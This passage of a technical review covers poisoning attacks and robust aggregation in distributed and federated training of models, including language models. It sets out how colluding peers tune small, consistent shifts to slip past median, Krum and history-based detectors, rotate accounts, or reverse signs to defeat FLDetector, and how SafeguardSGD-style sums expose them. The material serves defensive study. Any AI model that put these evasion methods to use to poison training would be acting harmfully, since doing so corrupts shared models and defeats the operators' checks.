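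These values indicate a far weaker signal than those under plain averaging, so the filter still removed most of it. The signal was usually stronger when more clients watermarked. When four of the 30 clients used CamoMark and pooled their data for the test, the p-value for Qwen on instructions fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Results for the smallest model were less consistent, with p-values of 0.104 for three clients and 0.025 for four.

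CamoMark also survived nearest-neighbor mixing followed by Multi-Krum when clients had different data. Its p-value was 0.00009 when the data differed most and 0.01 when they differed least, which fits the general rule that signals are easier to hide when honest updates vary more.

A loss test would probably have accepted these updates as well, though Huang and colleagues did not try one. Perplexity on ordinary web text rose by at most 1.6% compared with unwatermarked training and plain averaging, and it fell in about half the settings. CamoMark succeeds because each client shifts its updates in a consistent direction over 150 or 300 rounds, by an amount small enough in any single round to pass for honest variation. Planting a working backdoor may require a stronger signal than leaving a detectable statistical trace.

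## Finding malicious drift across few rounds

CamoMark's small shifts survived because the filters checked each round separately. A network that keeps a record of each peer can also add up that peer's updates over many rounds, which makes a steady push much harder to hide. But DiLoCo's main experiment had only 128 rounds of updates to add up.

### Why a sum reveals what one round hides

In the simple noise model, an honest peer deviates from the other peers in a different direction each round, so after R rounds the sum of its deviations is about √R times as long as a single one. If a peer always pushes in the same direction, its pushes add up to R times the length of a single push, so even a small push eventually outgrows the noise.

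In the earlier attack on the median, four colluders among 20 peers all send the honest mean plus a shift z of about 0.157 standard deviations. Suppose an honest update has a mean squared distance of 1 from the honest mean in every round. After R rounds, the mean squared distance between the summed updates of two honest peers is 2R, while the distance between a colluder's sum and an honest peer's, measured the same way, is R + z²R².

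| Rounds | Squared distance between two honest sums | Between an honest sum and a colluder's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 41 | 82 | 82.6 |
| 128 | 256 | 533 |

At first the colluders look more typical than honest peers. The two distances become equal after 1/z² rounds, about 41 here, after which the colluders are the outliers. With eight attackers, z is 0.67 and the colluders stand out after three rounds.

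An aggregation rule that ignores who sent each value cannot tell whether an outlier comes from the same peer every round. Suppose that in every round one of ten peers sends 10 and the others send 0. If the same peer always sends the 10, it may well be malicious, and the true mean is then 0. If a different peer sends it each time, the peers may all be honest and occasionally draw a rare batch, and the true mean is then 1. A median or Krum receives the same ten numbers either way, so it must be wrong in one case. Karimireddy and colleagues use this weakness to prove that rules without memory of individual peers fail against attacks coordinated over time.

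### Removing peers whose sums stray

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) turned this idea into a test for convex problems. Over T steps, an honest machine's average gradient should lie within about 1/√T of the true average, so the server removes any machine outside that range. A second test measures how closely each machine's gradients align with the model's movement since the start, which limits the damage from machines that pass the first.

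Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in an algorithm called SafeguardSGD. It starts by trusting every worker and then repeats these steps.

1. The server divides each trusted worker's gradient by the number of trusted workers and adds it to two running sums for that worker. One sum restarts after a short window and the other after a long one.
2. For each window, the server finds a worker whose sum lies close to the sums of more than half the workers. That worker's sum serves as the median.
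3. The server removes every worker whose sum, in either window, is too far from the median.
4. It averages the gradients of the remaining workers and updates the model.

In the experiments, the threshold for "too far" was 1.5 times the radius of the smallest ball that is centered on one worker's sum and contains the sums of just over half the workers. This threshold had a fixed minimum for the early steps. Ten workers, four of them malicious, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Without malicious gradients, accuracy was 91.7%. Krum was tested against only three attackers because it cannot tolerate four among ten workers.

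| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shift (z = 0.3) | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed signs | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Gradients multiplied by −0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |

SafeguardSGD caught all four malicious workers in the hidden-shift attack within 150 steps. The distances between workers' sums also fit the simple model. After 100 steps, honest workers' sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, and a malicious worker's sum was at least 12.5 from an honest one. The model predicts that the malicious-to-honest distance is √((1 + 100 × 0.3²)/2), or 2.2, times the distance between honest workers. The measured ratio is at least 2.0 to 2.4, depending on which honest distance is used.

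The last attack in the table stays just below the removal threshold. SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers, but accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the same attack lowered accuracy by 8 points, from 68% to 60%. When the attackers multiplied their gradients by −0.7 instead, SafeguardSGD caught between one and four of them in each CIFAR-10 run. It caught none of the workers that sent old gradients, but these did almost no harm.

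The windows stop an attacker from using a long period of honest behavior to hide a short attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that the 2018 algorithm, which sums over the whole run, let four workers behave honestly for most of training and then send their gradients multiplied by −5 for five passes over the data, because their total deviation stayed within the range of honest workers. An attack early in training made the model diverge within one pass, while one near the end reduced accuracy to 11%, and it never recovered above 40%.

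Karimireddy and colleagues object that the theory behind SafeguardSGD assumes a hard limit on gradient noise, which even normally distributed noise would exceed. This matters less for pseudo-gradients, because AdamW roughly limits how far each parameter can move in a round. They also consider it risky to remove a worker permanently on suspicion.

The evidence from language models is indirect. In the SENTINEL experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that comparing workers' signals with the current average was not enough to stop workers who sent outdated signals. Verifiers needed running averages. Early in training, the verifiers also wrongly flagged many honest workers, because the signals were still changing too much to set reliable thresholds. A run with few rounds has little time to get past that stage.

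### Does infrequent exchange hide drift or expose it?

SafeguardSGD compared workers about 70,000 times in its experiments, and its windows covered 500 and 3,000 comparisons. DiLoCo's main experiment ran for a similar number of inner steps, 64,000, but its workers exchanged pseudo-gradients only 128 times.

Suppose the network combines each round's updates with a median and also keeps a running sum for each peer. If the peers' data do not differ, the attackers' push in one round grows like √H. The attackers stand out after 41 rounds at any H, so their total push by then also grows like √H. If nobody removes them, their total push over the full run falls like 1/√H. The next table shows both totals for four attackers among 20 peers, as a share of honest progress over all 64,000 steps. It uses the earlier example, with σ² = 100 and a signal of length 1.

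| H | Rounds in the run | Inner steps before attackers stand out | Push by then | Push if never removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 41 | 0.10% | 157% |
| 30 | 2,133 | 1,230 | 0.55% | 29% |
| 500 | 128 | 20,500 | 2.3% | 7% |

Infrequent exchange therefore limits attackers in a network without memory, but it makes a network with memory slower to detect them. At H = 500, detection takes a third of the run. Memory still cuts the push from 7% to 2.3% there, but it helps far more at H = 30.

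A practical detector also needs a margin to avoid removing honest peers. With SafeguardSGD's factor of 1.5, removal takes 3.5/z² rounds, or about 142. At H = 30 that is 4,260 inner steps, during which the attackers get a push of 1.9%. At H = 500 the run ends before then, so the detector removes nobody.

Attackers who know about the test can choose a smaller shift that reaches the level of honest noise only in the last round. That shift is z = √(H/N), where N is the total number of inner steps. It gives a total push of ησ√N, which doesn't depend on H, so exchanging updates less often doesn't change how much drift these attackers can hide. In the example, the push is about 4% of honest progress whether peers exchange updates after every step or every 500 steps.

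Alistarh and colleagues prove a lower bound that supports the same conclusion. When a fraction α of the machines is malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of α/√T on every convex problem, where T is the number of samples each machine has drawn. The bound depends on the number of samples, not the number of messages, so changing the exchange schedule cannot lower it.

These calculations assume that noise is independent between steps and between peers, that the inner learning rate and the total number of steps stay fixed, and that every account takes part in every round. They also assume that updates are dense and have enough independent entries that distances vary little by chance. No one appears to have tested the count of rounds in DiLoCo itself.

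### When honest peers drift too

The count of 41 rounds depends most on the assumption that honest deviations do not repeat. If a peer always trains on legal documents, its updates deviate in the same direction every round, and the sum of its deviations grows in proportion to R, just as an attacker's does.

Let f be the share of an honest peer's squared deviation that repeats from round to round. Attackers eventually stand out only if z² is larger than f, and this takes (1 − f)/(z² − f) rounds. For four attackers among 20, z² is about 0.025, so the attackers never become the outliers if more than about 2.5% of the honest squared deviation repeats.

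Long rounds make this worse, because noise partly cancels within a round but lasting differences do not. Infrequent exchange therefore does hide malicious drift when data differ. In the earlier example with ζ² = 1, f is 1% at H = 1, 23% at H = 30 and 83% at H = 500. Four attackers stand out after 67 rounds at H = 1 but never at H = 30 or 500. Eight attackers stand out after four rounds at H = 30 but never at H = 500.

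Better use of history cannot remove this limit entirely, because Ruan and colleagues prove that their lower bounds on the error from data differences hold with or without local momentum. Assigning every peer random text from the same corpus is more promising.

Some repetition could remain even then, since DiLoCo peers keep their own AdamW averages between rounds. An operator with access to the separate updates could measure this repetition by subtracting each round's mean and comparing each peer's deviations in successive rounds. The average cosine similarity between these deviations estimates f. There seems to be no published value of f for DiLoCo, although it would show directly whether a detector based on sums could work.

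### New accounts and changing roles

An account's history helps detect an attacker only if the attacker keeps using that account. An attacker who opens a new account every 40 rounds never accumulates a 41st round of history. At H = 500, this takes four accounts for each place in the network over DiLoCo's 128 rounds. At H = 30, it takes 54 accounts over the same number of training steps. More frequent exchange therefore makes evasion harder, provided each new account takes money or effort to open.

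A network could leave newcomers' updates out of the average for their first 41 rounds. In Covenant-72B, where a round took about 21 minutes, this delay would have lasted about 14 hours. At H = 500 in a 128-round run, newcomers would miss a third of the training. An attacker can behave well during the delay, so it makes each new account more work to set up but does not identify attackers. Covenant-72B's contributors could at least have built up long histories. There were at least 70 of them over about 6,200 rounds, so the network used an average of up to 1,500 updates from each.

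Malicious behavior can also move between existing accounts, for example when an attacker takes over one machine after another. SafeguardSGD can partly handle this by readmitting all excluded accounts at the end of each long window, and it kept good accuracy under the hidden-shift attack with these resets. But Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) point out in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that attackers have no reason to wait for a window to end before switching.

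They also measured the drawback of a long memory. Seventeen workers, eight of them malicious, trained a small network on handwritten digits, and a new random group became malicious at regular intervals. Worker momentum of 0.99, which averages over roughly 100 rounds, failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. Momentum of 0.9 still worked well when the group changed every 20 rounds, but a shorter memory removes less noise. At 0.9, the remaining noise is 0.23 of its single-round level, which still hides a shift of 0.16 of that level. Exposing that shift takes momentum of about 0.95.

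DynaBRO, a method by Dorfman and colleagues, avoids this conflict by averaging within each round instead of across rounds. Workers usually compute a few gradients at the current model but occasionally compute many. The server applies a robust rule to averages over different numbers of gradients and uses the differences between the results to correct its estimate. Workers can change roles between rounds without doing harm, because the method keeps no history. The convergence rate also holds if roles change partway through up to about √T of the T rounds, or about 11 of 128, ignoring constants.

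Long DiLoCo rounds offer some of the same protection, because an attacker cannot avoid the averaging within a pseudo-gradient by changing accounts between rounds. This is an argument for a large H in open networks that cannot track identities.

### Adding up compressed messages

A SparseLoCo peer may send only one entry in 64, so a single message reveals little about its full update. Adding up its messages over time recovers some of the missing information. If error feedback had no decay, the sum of a peer's messages would equal the sum of its updates, plus what its buffer held at the start, minus what the buffer holds now. A malicious peer could claim in any one round that a strange message was left over from its buffer, but it could not keep claiming this without the sum of its messages drifting.

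With SparseLoCo's decay of 0.95, much of an honest peer's contribution decays before the peer sends it, so the sum is incomplete. Coverage is also slow, since a peer that chose entries at random would send a value for only 48% of them in 41 rounds and 87% in 128. For sparse messages, 41 rounds is therefore probably too low an estimate, although colluders who keep pushing the same few entries could become detectable much sooner.

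Storing the full sum of each peer's updates would take terabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model. A validator could instead project each update onto 10,000 random directions and store only the sum of the projections, which would preserve squared distances to within about 1.4%. The validator would have to keep the directions secret, because attackers who knew them could push in directions that the projection misses.

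### Attacks designed to stay consistent

Many attacks partly cancel themselves out across rounds. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) examined two existing attacks on federated learning and found that more than a third of the entries in the malicious updates often changed sign from one round to the next. To avoid this, their own attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training.

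The malicious clients do not need to see honest updates or know which defense is in use. They subtract an estimate of their own contribution from the last change in the shared model, and use the result to estimate how large each entry of their update should be. They then check whether the model has moved in their chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If it has not, a defense is probably blocking them, and they reduce the size of their updates.

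In the main tests, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, and a random tenth took part in each round. Genuine clients made one pass over their own data before sending an update. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

| Defense | No attack | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.6% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 90.0% |
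| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 35.0% | 36.0% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% |

FLDetector's failure shows that the way a defense uses history matters. It looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, but PoisonedFL's malicious clients send unusually consistent ones. Longer local training did not help either, as the model ended up close to random guessing with one to ten passes over the data per round. Because the attack succeeded almost completely with just one pass, it is unclear from this test whether longer rounds slowed it down.

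Xie and colleagues then built a detector that counts how many signs each client changes between rounds and flags suspicious consistency. It accurately caught the original attack. To evade it, the attackers reversed randomly chosen signs each round and gave those entries tiny values. Once they reversed about 8% of the signs, the detector caught no attackers, and the attack still ruined the model.

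A detector that adds up whole updates should be harder to evade in this way. Reversing 8% of the signs leaves about 92% of the steady push in place, so the sum still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. By the 1/z² rule, detection would take only about 1.2 times as long. Xie and colleagues did not test SafeguardSGD, and detection would be harder in their setting because genuine clients had different data and each client took part in only about one round in ten, so its sum would grow slowly.

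### Peers that take part only sometimes

Partial participation also creates rounds in which most of the peers present are malicious, even if malicious peers are a small minority overall. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) addresses this with DeMoA, in which the server stores a momentum vector for every client and applies the robust rule to all of them in every round, including those of absent clients. The malicious share that the rule has to tolerate therefore stays the same whoever takes part.

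If each client takes part with probability p, and α here is the weight of a new gradient, the updates are

m ← (1 − αp)m + α × (new gradient) for a client that takes part,
m ← (1 − αp)m for an absent client.

Old information therefore fades at the same rate for every client. Leaving absent clients' vectors unchanged would be simpler, but random participation would then add more noise.

Otsuka and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and 10% participation. Methods that applied centered clipping only to the participating clients collapsed after encountering a malicious majority during the first pass over the data. DeMoA remained stable and reached the highest final accuracy in most settings, although it did poorly with some other aggregation rules. With the paper's example constants, the theorem applies at 10% participation only if fewer than 0.2%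 of clients are malicious, compared with 20% in the experiment.

The proof also shows that the error caused by data differences does not grow as participation falls. But it assumes one gradient per exchange and a model that changes slowly enough for old momentum to remain useful. At 10% participation, a client's last contribution is about nine rounds old on average, which would be 4,500 inner steps at H = 500. Regular participation would reduce this delay. In an open network, accounts that send harmful updates and then leave would keep some influence until their stored momentum faded. Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks aimed at the stored momentum to future work.
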